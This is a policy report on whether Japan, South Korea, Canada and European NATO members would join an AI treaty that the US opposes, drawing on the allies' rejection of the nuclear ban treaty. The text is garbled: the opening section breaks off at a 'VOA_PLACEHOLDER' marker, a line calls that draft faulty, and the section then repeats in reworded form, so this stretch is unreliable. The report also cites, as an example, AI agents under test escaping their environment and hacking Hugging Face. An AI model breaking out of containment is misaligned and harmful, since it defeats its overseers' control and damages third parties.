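# Would US allies join an AI treaty that Washington opposes?

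## The allies, the American guarantees and the kinds of AI treaty at issue

Japan, South Korea, Canada and most of Europe rely on the United States for military protection and for much of their advanced AI. Many of their leaders want international rules for AI, but the US government rejects global governance of it. If other countries wrote an AI treaty anyway, each ally would have to decide whether to join despite US opposition.

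The allies considered here are countries that the United States has promised by treaty to help defend. In AI they are middle powers, meaning advanced economies other than the United States and China that have some influence over the technology. Few of them have a company that builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Four cases cover most of the variation: the European members of NATO (the North Atlantic alliance, 30 of whose 32 members are European), Japan, South Korea, and Canada, which belongs to NATO and shares an air defence command with the United States. Austria and Ireland are in the European Union but not in NATO, so they have no American guarantee to lose.

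### What the United States has promised

The best-known guarantee is Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949. Under it, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, and each of the others must help by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Washington must therefore do something, but it can decide whether to send troops, weapons or something less. European negotiators wanted wording closer to the Brussels Treaty of 1948, in which Britain, France and the Low Countries had promised one another all the military aid in their power. American negotiators refused an automatic commitment to fight because the US Constitution leaves declarations of war to Congress.

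In Article 8 of the same treaty, each NATO member undertakes not to enter into any international engagement that conflicts with the alliance treaty. A duty to report AI incidents seems unlikely to conflict with it, but a ban that covered military AI might, if it stopped a member from fighting alongside American forces that use the banned systems.

The 1960 security treaty with Japan applies only to attacks on territory that Japan administers. In such an attack, each country "would act to meet the common danger" in line with its own constitution. Again, the text does not specify the action. Japan has no duty to help if someone attacks the United States elsewhere, but in return it lets US forces use bases in Japan. The 1953 treaty with South Korea uses almost the same wording but covers attacks in the Pacific area. The US Senate approved it with an understanding that the United States must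 help only against an external attack, and only on territory that it recognises as lawfully under South Korean control, so the treaty would not oblige Washington to join a war that Seoul started. Neither Asian treaty has an equivalent of NATO's Article 8.

The promise to defend Canada comes from NATO. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command set up in 1957 and put on a treaty footing in 1958, warns both governments of air and missile attack and controls the airspace over the continent. The NORAD agreement contains no pledge to fight for Canada, but it makes the two countries' defences hard to separate, because bombers or missiles that come over the Arctic cross Canada on their way to American cities. It would therefore be strange for Washington to threaten to stop defending Canadian airspace, and the threat would be harder to believe than the same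 threat against a country an ocean away.

The United States can leave any of these arrangements on one year's notice. A 2023 law forbids a president to withdraw from NATO without the consent of Congress or two thirds of the Senate, but no similar law covers the other arrangements. Apart from Article 8, nothing in the texts makes American help depend on which other treaties an ally joins. The texts also don't specify how much help the United States must give, so a president angry with an ally over AI could give much less than the ally expected without violating the treaty.

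The treaties also do not mention nuclear weapons. The American promise to deter attacks on an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary, is called extended deterrence, or the nuclear umbrella. Ordinary deterrence means persuading an enemy that it will lose more than it gains by attacking one's own country. Extending that threat to protect another country is harder to make believable, because the protector would be risking its own cities for someone else's. The promise rests on policy statements that presidents and ministers renew, rather than on a ratified text. In their 2022 Strategic Concept, for instance, NATO leaders called the alliance's strategic nuclear forces, above all the American ones, the supreme guarantee of its security. American troops on allied soil and regular nuclear consultations are meant to make such statements credible.

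An American promise to defend an ally has to convince both the enemy and the ally, and the ally is harder to convince. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, wrote in his memoirs that a five per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but the Europeans needed ninety-five per cent to feel safe. His figures were a quip, but if he was roughly right, a hint that America might not keep its promise could alarm Japan or Poland even if it did not embolden Russia or China.

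### Three kinds of AI treaty

An ally might accept one kind of AI treaty and refuse another, so it helps to separate them by what a member would have to do.

- A **reporting treaty** requires safety testing and the reporting of incidents. Take the events of July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under a reporting treaty, the government responsible for the developer would have to notify the other members within a fixed time. States accepted a similar duty for nuclear accidents in 1986, within months of Chernobyl.
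- An **inspection treaty** creates an international body with power to set standards and verify compliance. A member would have to let that body's inspectors into a data centre, say, and show them records of how much computing power went into training a model. The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.
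- A **limits treaty** caps or forbids some frontier AI development. A member would have to prohibit any training run above an agreed amount of computing power, for its own companies and for foreign ones on its soil.

A real proposal could combine these kinds of treaty. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express by a defence and technology adviser, suggests requiring everyone to report incidents across borders but applying IAEA-style verification only to the most capable systems.

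As far as public reporting shows, governments were not negotiating any of the three kinds of treaty in November 2026. The nearest thing was a call in September by a group of national leaders for governments to report serious incidents to one another and for the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is a binding AI treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not require states to report AI incidents to one another, admit inspectors or cap development. Any judgement about how allies would treat a frontier AI treaty must therefore rely on evidence from other treaties and on what these governments have done about AI short of a treaty.

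### Washington's position

US policy has hardly changed in more than a year. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In February 2026 he told a summit in India to reject global governance firmly, and promoted an export programme that would let other countries build on American AI. The White House summarises the speech in *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

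Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France, a NATO ally, had used its turn as Council president to call the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He said that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". The administration now uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (News, 2026) also reports him saying that there was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. He said that other governments should regulate for their own people, as American legislators would for theirs, and that the UN's job was to share best practices.

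Those words rule out a limits treaty and nearly rule out an inspection treaty, since he dismissed the idea of a "global regulator" in the same speech, as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. His position on a reporting treaty is less clear. He didn't condemn testing or incident reports themselves, but he warned that dialogue must not "drift" toward global governance, and an official who worries about drift may well object to a modest treaty because of what it could become. Washington would probably oppose a reporting treaty run by a UN body, and would mind much less if allies agreed to notify one another. This is an inference, since nobody has yet proposed such a text to Washington.

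At home, the administration prefers promises by companies. Days after the Security Council meeting, President Trump announced a voluntary accord in which AI companies pledged internal monitoring of their models, a team to verify it, outside auditors and independent board oversight. He called the pledges "morally binding", according to The Indian Express, but no court can enforce them. Some of the pledges overlap with what a reporting treaty would require, so an ally could argue that it was only turning into law what American firms had already agreed to do.

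The administration has been willing to talk to China about the same risks. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a regular US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents. It did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). A week later the alert mechanism was still not working, and the two governments were relying on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA (2026), which cites Reuters.

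Xi and Trump then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific economic summit. The meeting produced very little in writing. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, and Washington had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. In Chinese state media, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks.

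The most specific result came from Bessent, who told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He gave two versions of the agreement. In one, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes; in the other, no "major military operation" starts without a person involved, which is a good deal narrower. Both are in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither version appeared in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA_PLACEHOLDER

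The draft above broke off at a faulty source marker and should be discarded. The complete section follows.

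## The allies, the American guarantees and the kinds of AI treaty at issue

Japan, South Korea, Canada and most of Europe rely on the United States for military protection and for much of their advanced AI. Many of their leaders want international rules for AI, while the US government rejects global governance of it. If other countries wrote an AI treaty anyway, each of these allies would have to decide whether to join despite US opposition.

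The allies in this report are countries that the United States has promised by treaty to help defend. They are also middle powers in AI, meaning advanced economies other than the United States and China that have some influence over the technology. Few of them have a company that builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Four cases cover most of the variation among them: the European members of NATO (the North Atlantic alliance, 30 of whose 32 members are European), Japan, South Korea, and Canada, which belongs to NATO and also shares an air defence command with the United States. Austria and Ireland are in the European Union but not in NATO, so they have no American guarantee to lose.

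### What the United States has promised

The best-known guarantee is Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949. It treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all, and requires each of the others to help by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Washington must therefore do something, but it can decide whether to send troops, weapons or something less. The negotiators chose this loose wording deliberately. The Europeans wanted something closer to the Brussels Treaty of 1948, in which Britain, France and the Low Countries had promised one another all the military aid in their power. The American side refused an automatic commitment to fight because the US Constitution leaves declarations of war to Congress.

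Under Article 8 of the North Atlantic Treaty, each NATO member undertakes not to enter into any international engagement that conflicts with that treaty. A duty to report AI incidents seems unlikely to conflict with it, but a ban that covered military AI might, if it stopped a member from fighting alongside American forces that use the banned systems.

The 1960 security treaty with Japan applies only to attacks on territory that Japan administers. If one occurs, each country "would act to meet the common danger" in line with its own constitution, and again the text does not specify the action. Japan has no duty to help if someone attacks the United States elsewhere, but it provides the use of bases in return for US protection. The 1953 treaty with South Korea uses almost the same wording for attacks in the Pacific area. When the US Senate approved it, senators added an understanding that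 the United States must help only against an external attack, and only on territory that it recognises as lawfully under South Korean control, so Washington would have no duty to join a war that Seoul started. Neither Asian treaty has an equivalent of NATO's Article 8.

The American promise to defend Canada comes from NATO. NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, is a joint command that has warned both governments of air and missile attack and controlled the airspace over the continent since 1957, but the agreement behind it contains no pledge to fight for Canada. It does make the two countries' defences hard to separate, because bombers or missiles that come over the Arctic cross Canada on their way to American cities. An American threat to stop defending Canadian airspace would therefore be harder to believe than the same threat against a country overseas.

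The United States can leave any of these arrangements on one year's notice. For NATO alone, Congress passed a law in 2023 that forbids the president to withdraw without an act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Apart from Article 8, nothing in the texts makes American help depend on which other treaties an ally joins. But the texts also don't specify how much help the United States must give, so a president angry with an ally over AI could give much less than the ally expected without violating the treaty.

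The three defence treaties do not mention nuclear weapons. The United States offers nuclear protection through extended deterrence, or the "nuclear umbrella", a promise to deter attacks on an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Ordinary deterrence means persuading an enemy that it would lose more than it gained by attacking one's own country. Extended deterrence makes the same threat on an ally's behalf, which is harder to make believable because the protector would be risking its own cities for another country's. The promise rests on policy statements that presidents and ministers renew, not on a ratified text. In their 2022 Strategic Concept, for instance, NATO leaders called the alliance's strategic nuclear forces, above all the American ones, the supreme guarantee of its security. Washington backs such statements with troops on allied soil and regular nuclear consultations.

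The promise has to convince both the enemy and the ally, and the ally is harder to convince. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, wrote in his memoirs that a five per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed ninety-five per cent to feel safe. His figures were a quip, but if he was roughly right, an American hint that would change nothing in Moscow or Beijing could still alarm Tokyo or Warsaw.

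### Three kinds of AI treaty

An ally might accept one kind of AI treaty and refuse another, so it helps to separate the kinds by what a member would have to do.

- A **reporting treaty** requires safety testing and the reporting of incidents. Take the events of July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under a reporting treaty, the government responsible for the developer would have to notify the other members within a fixed time. States accepted a similar duty for nuclear accidents in 1986, within months of Chernobyl.
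- An **inspection treaty** creates an international body with power to set standards and verify compliance. A member would have to let that body's inspectors into a data centre, say, and show them records of how much computing power went into training a model. The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.
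- A **limits treaty** caps or forbids some frontier AI development. A member would have to prohibit any training run above an agreed amount of computing power, for its own companies and for foreign ones on its soil.

A proposal could combine these kinds of treaty. In *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, a defence and technology adviser suggests mandatory incident reporting across borders, with IAEA-style verification only for the most capable systems.

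As far as public reporting shows, governments were not negotiating any of the three kinds of treaty in November 2026. The closest step came in September, when a group of national leaders asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). One binding AI treaty exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not require states to report AI incidents to one another, admit inspectors or cap development. Any judgement about how allies would treat a frontier AI treaty therefore has to rely on other treaties and on what these governments have done about AI short of a treaty.

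### Washington's position

The American position has hardly changed in more than a year. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. At a summit in India in February 2026, he urged governments to reject it too and promoted an export programme that would let them build on American AI. His remarks are in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

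Kratsios was back at the Security Council on 23 September 2026. France, a NATO ally, had called the meeting as the Council's president, and it was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Kratsios said that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", as quoted in News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). (The administration now uses "superintelligence" for AI in general.) He saw no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures, and he told other governments to regulate for their own people, as American legislators would for theirs.

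Those words rule out a limits treaty. He also came close to ruling out an inspection treaty when, in the same speech, he dismissed the idea of a "global regulator" (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). His position on a reporting treaty is less clear. He did not condemn testing or incident reports as such, but he warned that dialogue must not "drift" towards global governance, and an official with that worry may well object to a modest treaty because of what it could become. Washington would probably oppose a reporting treaty under a UN body, and would probably mind less if allies simply agreed to notify one another. This is an inference, since nobody has yet presented Washington with such a text.

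At home the administration prefers voluntary pledges by companies. Days after the Security Council meeting, President Trump announced an accord in which AI companies pledged internal monitoring of their models, a team to verify it, outside auditors and independent board oversight. He called the pledges "morally binding", according to The Indian Express, but they have no legal force. Some of them overlap with what a reporting treaty would require, so an ally could argue that joining one would only turn into law what American firms had already agreed to do.

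The administration has also been willing to discuss these risks with China. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a regular US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, but did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Days before the two presidents met again, the alert mechanism was still not operational, according to VOA (2026), which cites Reuters.

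That meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced very little in writing. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent gave the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and once, much more narrowly, as requiring a person's involvement before any "major military operation" starts, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

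Neither version appeared in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its published account. Neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the new agreement, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. The American view of treaties did not soften in Shenzhen. In his remarks at the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports.

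The talks with Beijing make it awkward for Washington to object to allies exchanging incident reports with each other, since it has agreed to exchange them with its main rival. But the talks also let Washington tell allies who want a treaty that the two countries that matter are already dealing with the problem.

### What would count as defiance

The alliance constrains an ally's choice only while Washington opposes the treaty. If a later president supported it or was indifferent, allies' dependence on the United States would stop holding them back and might even push them to join. Trump has about two years left in office, and treaties often take longer than that to negotiate. Opposition also varies in strength. A government that stays out of a treaty may leave its allies alone, lobby them to stay out too, or threaten consequences if they join.

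"Defying" Washington covers a similar range. The smallest step is to sign a declaration, which creates no legal duties; the leaders of Germany and Canada did so in September 2026 and those of Japan and South Korea did not. A government can go further and vote at the UN to open negotiations, or take part in them, and still decline to join the resulting treaty. If it signs, the general law of treaties places it under only a weak obligation not to defeat the treaty's purpose before it takes effect. Ratification makes the treaty binding, and in most democracies it needs the approval of parliament. How far ratifying defies Washington depends on what the treaty requires. A duty to report incidents at home might do almost no harm to an ally's relations with Washington, but a duty to keep untested American models off its market would put it in direct conflict with American companies, and very likely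 with the US government.

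## Why every NATO member rejected the nuclear ban treaty

American allies have faced the choice of whether to join a treaty that Washington opposes before. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, usually called the nuclear ban treaty, over US objections. By December 2026 it had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it (Asagiri, *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review*, 2026). None of NATO's 32 members has signed it, and neither have Japan, South Korea or Australia.

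The allies' rejection of the nuclear ban treaty may be only weak evidence that they would reject an AI treaty that Washington opposes. The nuclear treaty outlaws the weapons with which the United States promises to protect them, and they may have rejected it for that reason, perhaps even if Washington had not opposed it. Most conceivable AI treaties would not outlaw anything comparable.

### What Article 1 forbids

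Article 1 lists what treaty members must never do. Some of its bans, such as those on building, testing or possessing nuclear weapons, would require nothing new of most allies, because they had already given up such weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The provisions on stationing, threats and assistance are the ones that cause problems for them.

The ban on stationing, in Article 1(g), is the easiest to apply. A party to the treaty may not let anyone station, install or deploy nuclear weapons on its territory. Under NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements, the United States keeps bombs at European bases, and allied air forces train to drop them in a war. Governments rarely confirm the locations, but analysts usually list Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Hill (2021), a former NATO legal adviser, explains in *NATO and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear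 Weapons*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that the United States keeps control of the bombs. NATO has always argued that this makes the arrangement compatible with the NPT, which forbids transferring nuclear weapons to other states. That argument does not work for the ban treaty, because Article 1(g) applies no matter who controls the weapons. Hill treats the conflict between nuclear sharing and the ban treaty as beyond dispute. A host country could join only if it had the bombs removed.

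Article 1(d) of the treaty forbids its members to use nuclear weapons or threaten to use them. The Chatham House paper concludes that an ally under the American nuclear umbrella probably doesn't break this rule, even though it benefits from a nuclear threat. Merely subscribing to a policy of deterrence is too vague an act to count as a threat of force under international law.

Article 1(e) of the ban treaty matters most for Japan, South Korea and the NATO members that host no bombs. It forbids a party to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone, in any way, to do something that the treaty prohibits. Japan has long had a policy of not possessing, producing or admitting nuclear weapons, and the United States withdrew its own from South Korea in 1991, so neither country would have to remove any. But both governments regularly ask Washington to reaffirm that it would use nuclear weapons for them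 if necessary, and both discuss nuclear deterrence with American officials. These requests and discussions very likely encourage the United States to keep the weapons and to threaten their use.

A Harvard study that the Chatham House paper cites concluded that a country joining the ban treaty would have to renounce the nuclear umbrella but could remain allied to a nuclear-armed state. On that reading, Japan could join and keep both its 1960 security treaty with the United States and the American bases. But it would have to tell Washington, and in effect Beijing and Pyongyang, that it no longer wanted American nuclear weapons to protect it.

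Everyday military cooperation raises smaller problems. Some commentators argue that treaty members can fight alongside a nuclear-armed state as long as their own task has no link to a prohibited activity, and Hill finds this persuasive, at least in theory. He is less sure that a member could let aircraft fly through its airspace during an operation in which NATO might consider using nuclear weapons. Article 5 of the ban treaty also makes members responsible for stopping prohibited conduct by people and companies under their jurisdiction. A company that sells communications equipment to NATO might worry that its product would end up in a system connected to nuclear forces.

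An AI treaty that set limits could cause the same difficulty if members promised not to assist anyone in training a forbidden model. A Dutch company that sells chipmaking machines, or a Korean one that sells memory chips, might then put its government in breach by supplying American customers. A treaty that only required reporting would not need such a provision.

### The votes of 2016 and 2017

Before negotiations on a ban began, 24 of the 28 countries then in NATO took part in a 2016 UN working group in Geneva on new legal measures for nuclear disarmament, as did Japan, South Korea and Australia. Rauf, in *Initiatives and multilateral treaties on nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation and arms control*, says they argued for gradual "building blocks" instead of a ban. By the last day, 19 August, delegates expected to agree on a report without a vote, but Australia demanded one. Supporters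 of a ban responded by passing an amendment from Guatemala that recommended negotiations outright, and the working group adopted the stronger report by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions.

In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution to open negotiations by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. Washington had urged NATO members in writing to vote no. Of the 28 members, 27 did, including the United States, and the Netherlands abstained. Japan, South Korea and Australia also voted no. Rauf records that, outside NATO, Sweden voted in favour while Finland and Switzerland abstained. The full General Assembly confirmed the decision in December.

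The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations, which opened in New York in March 2017. Japan sent its disarmament ambassador on the first day to explain why it would not join them. On 7 July the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, which had asked for the vote, cast the only vote against.

Within nine months, the Netherlands had abstained on opening the talks, joined them, and voted against the result. It joined mainly because of pressure from parliament. After a citizens' petition with more than 40,000 signatures forced a debate, members passed a motion on 28 April 2016 urging the government to take an active part in international negotiations on a ban. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, a political scientist who wrote about the treaty for Good Authority in 2017, says the legislature required the government to attend.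 According to the Chatham House paper, the government was also about to chair an NPT meeting in Vienna and wanted to follow every disarmament process.

Parliament could send Dutch diplomats to the talks, but the government still decided how they voted. They voted against the treaty, explaining that it was incompatible with the country's NATO obligations, had inadequate verification provisions, and undermined the NPT. The first objection was correct on the plain words of Article 1(g), since the Netherlands hosts American bombs. The Dutch case shows that a parliament can get an ally to join negotiations against American advice. It is much weaker evidence of how the same ally would vote on a text it could accept without breaking an existing commitment.

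### NATO's stated reasons

NATO published its position on 20 September 2017, the day the treaty opened for signature. All 29 members had to agree on the wording. Hill thinks they may never before have commented jointly on a treaty that was not yet in force and that none of them supported. The members argued that a ban that included no nuclear-armed state would not reduce arsenals or make anyone safer. They also said that the treaty risked undermining the NPT and the IAEA inspections that support it, and that it ignored threats such as North Korea's nuclear programme. They refused to accept the treaty as evidence of customary international law, which can bind states even if they have not signed a treaty.

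They repeated most of this in December 2020, two months after Washington wrote to states that had ratified the treaty, urging them to withdraw. At their Brussels summit in June 2021, NATO leaders added the more direct reason that the treaty was inconsistent with the alliance's nuclear deterrence policy.

No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, which so far supports the claim that it would be ineffective. The treaty's supporters may agree with NATO about how dangerous Russia or North Korea is. According to the Chatham House paper, they reply that conditions will never be wholly favourable for disarmament and that progress on disarmament can itself improve them. They also value the treaty as a moral standard that might influence governments over time. Neither side can prove its case yet. NATO officials do complain, fairly, that campaigners put most of their effort into Western democracies.

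Allies could use the same argument against an AI treaty that excluded the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. It would be weaker there because treaty members could require testing before an American company sold a model in their markets, which would affect what the company did even if Washington stayed out. Members of the nuclear ban treaty have no comparable leverage over the American nuclear arsenal.

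The argument about the NPT depends partly on Article 18 of the ban treaty, which preserves members' obligations under existing agreements only where they are "consistent with the Treaty". Critics read this as placing the NPT below the ban, and the wording was one reason Singapore abstained. A 2018 Swiss government report found no legal conflict between the two treaties. Critics also object that the ban treaty does not require members to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, although the NPT does not require this either.

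Hill suspects the real worry is political. A government might join the ban, take public credit for it, and treat it as an alternative to the NPT, which has stricter inspections. That could happen somewhere, but it's a poor reason for Norway or Canada to stay out, since both already apply the Additional Protocol and would still be bound by it after joining the ban. Of NATO's stated arguments, this one seems the least likely to have determined any member's decision.

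### Whether NATO members could legally join

The statements of 2017 and 2020 did not claim that NATO membership legally prevents a state from joining the ban treaty. The three members that own nuclear weapons (the United States, Britain and France) and the five that host nuclear bombs could not join without completely changing their policy. The other 24 members neither own nor host nuclear weapons.

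Article 8 of the North Atlantic Treaty bars conflicting engagements, but it is not much of an obstacle for members without nuclear weapons on their soil, because NATO's nuclear policy is in political declarations and not in the treaty itself. Such a member could make a reasonable legal case for joining the ban treaty if it gave up its own claim to nuclear protection and stopped endorsing nuclear deterrence in NATO documents. Norwegian scholars who examined the question in 2018 cited Norway's policy of not admitting nuclear-armed ships to its waters in peacetime as a precedent. Norway used NATO's consultations to get other members to accept this policy, and it kept its nuclear protection.

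The same scholars conceded that some allies would probably regard joining the ban as a breach of solidarity. The Chatham House paper gives this more weight than the legal question. Hill doubts, for example, that a member of the ban treaty could keep its seat in the Nuclear Planning Group, where NATO governments discuss nuclear policy. (France has never belonged to the group, but it has its own nuclear weapons.) He also expects that other allies would try to penalize a member for joining, and notes that they could do so "on issues unrelated to nuclear weapons". This is linkage, the practice of making cooperation in one field depend on conduct in another. If allies are prepared to use it over nuclear weapons, they could also use it over an AI treaty, even one that created no legal conflict with the alliance.

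Hill's expectation deserves weight because he knows NATO from the inside, but no member has ever tried to join the ban treaty, so nobody has seen how the others would react. A member that did join would face opposition from nearly the whole alliance. Britain and France oppose the ban for their own reasons, and the members nearest Russia want more deterrence. On AI the alliance is split, as the German and Canadian signatures on the leaders' call of September 2026 showed. An ally that joined an AI treaty might anger the American president, but some European members would side with it.

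### Alliance or umbrella

One can separate the effect of the alliance from the effect of the nuclear umbrella by comparing states that have both with states that have only one or neither.

| States | American promise of defence | Rely on American nuclear weapons | Joined the nuclear ban treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria, Ireland, Malta | No | No | Yes |
| EU members of NATO | Yes | Yes, except France | None |
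| Japan, South Korea, Australia | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Zealand | Suspended in 1986 | No | Yes |
| Thailand, the Philippines | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the 23 EU countries in NATO has joined the treaty, while Austria, Ireland and Malta, three of the four EU countries outside NATO, have. Cyprus is the exception. EU countries share a market, a court and much of their foreign policy, which makes NATO membership a more likely explanation for the difference. It may not be the whole explanation, because Austria, Ireland and Malta are neutral, and a country that prefers neutrality may dislike nuclear weapons for the same reasons that it stays out of alliances.

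NATO's nuclear umbrella evidently has some influence even on countries it doesn't formally cover. Switzerland and Sweden, which has since joined NATO, both voted for the treaty in 2017 but then declined to sign it. The Swiss report of 2018 found that joining the treaty would not affect most military cooperation, but advised against it for the time being, partly because Switzerland's security depends on its neighbours and on NATO, and so to some extent on nuclear weapons.

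New Zealand and Australia signed the same defence treaty with the United States in 1951, but only New Zealand has joined the ban. The causes are hard to separate here too. New Zealand lost its US security guarantee in the 1980s because it refused to admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons. By 2017 it had gone three decades without US nuclear protection, and the ban required no change in its policy.

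Thailand and the Philippines provide a better test, because they joined while the United States was still committed to defending them. Washington promised to defend the Philippines in a 1951 treaty and Thailand in the Manila Pact of 1954, a commitment it reaffirmed in 1962. Both countries signed the ban on the first day it was open for signature, and Thailand also ratified it that day. Both had also helped to bring about the ban. Rauf notes that a Thai ambassador chaired the 2016 working group and that the Philippines was one of 22 sponsors of the resolution that created the group. Both countries attended the members' meeting in March 2025 as full parties, according to a draft United Nations report (2025).

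Joining the ban treaty did not end either country's alliance with the United States. The Philippines completed its ratification in February 2021, and two years later it gave American forces access to four more bases. It is the stronger example because it has a live territorial dispute with nuclear-armed China and depends heavily on American help. It joined anyway, so a defence treaty and a dangerous neighbour are not enough to keep an ally out.

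The Philippines and Thailand, US allies that joined the ban, do not base their defence policies on American nuclear weapons. A 1995 regional treaty already commits them to keep nuclear weapons off their territory, so joining required almost no change and did not disrupt American nuclear planning. The United States has also had a mutual defence treaty with most Latin American governments since 1947. Several of them, including Costa Rica, Panama and Peru, have joined the ban, and they too belong to a nuclear-free zone.

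This evidence favours the nuclear umbrella over the alliance itself as the explanation. But the states under the umbrella also tend to be richer, host more American troops and work more closely with the US armed forces, so the evidence cannot fully separate the umbrella's effect from these other factors. Washington may also simply care more about what Japan does than about what Thailand does. Still, the allies that refused were the ones whose own protection the treaty would have partly banned. A reporting treaty for AI would not put any ally in that position. A limits treaty that covered military AI might, and the chance would grow as American forces came to depend on such AI.

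Most allied governments also agreed with Washington that nuclear deterrence protects them, so their refusals shouldn't be read as simple obedience. Good Authority noted in 2017 that few European voters paid attention to nuclear weapons, so governments were under little pressure to reconsider. Most allies did not want the ban, so the nuclear record can't show how often American opposition stops allies from doing something they want to do. On AI, many of the same governments say they want international rules.

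### Which allies came to watch

An ally can show interest in the treaty without joining by attending its meetings as an observer. Observers can speak and submit papers but not vote, and attending does not oblige them to join. Observing should therefore appeal to allies whose governments or voters are curious about the treaty.

Several allies at first accepted the offer to observe the treaty's meetings. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway observed the first, in Vienna in June 2022, and all but the Netherlands returned for the second in late 2023. Norway told the second meeting that attending was not a step towards signing and that it fully supported NATO's nuclear deterrence. Italy, which hosts American nuclear bombs as Germany and Belgium do, observed none of the first three meetings, according to MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025).

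By the third meeting, in March 2025, the three remaining NATO observers had stopped coming. The Arms Control Association reported that Albania was the only NATO member present and that it left after the first day. The United Nations' draft report does not list Albania among the observers.

The treaty's first Review Conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026 and was due to run until 4 December. Representatives of more than 100 parties, signatories and observer states attended the opening, according to Báo Mới's *Khai mạc Hội nghị Kiểm điểm lần thứ nhất*. Germany had decided not to attend. Its foreign ministry said that the treaty contradicted German security interests and NATO obligations, and that Russia's war had shown that nuclear deterrence was indispensable, as quoted in Presse Augsburg's *Deutschland nimmt nicht an Atomwaffenverbotskonferenz teil*. Japan, where polls have found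 majority support for joining, did not plan to observe either, according to *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026). Early reports did not make clear whether Belgium, the Netherlands, Canada or South Korea had sent anyone.

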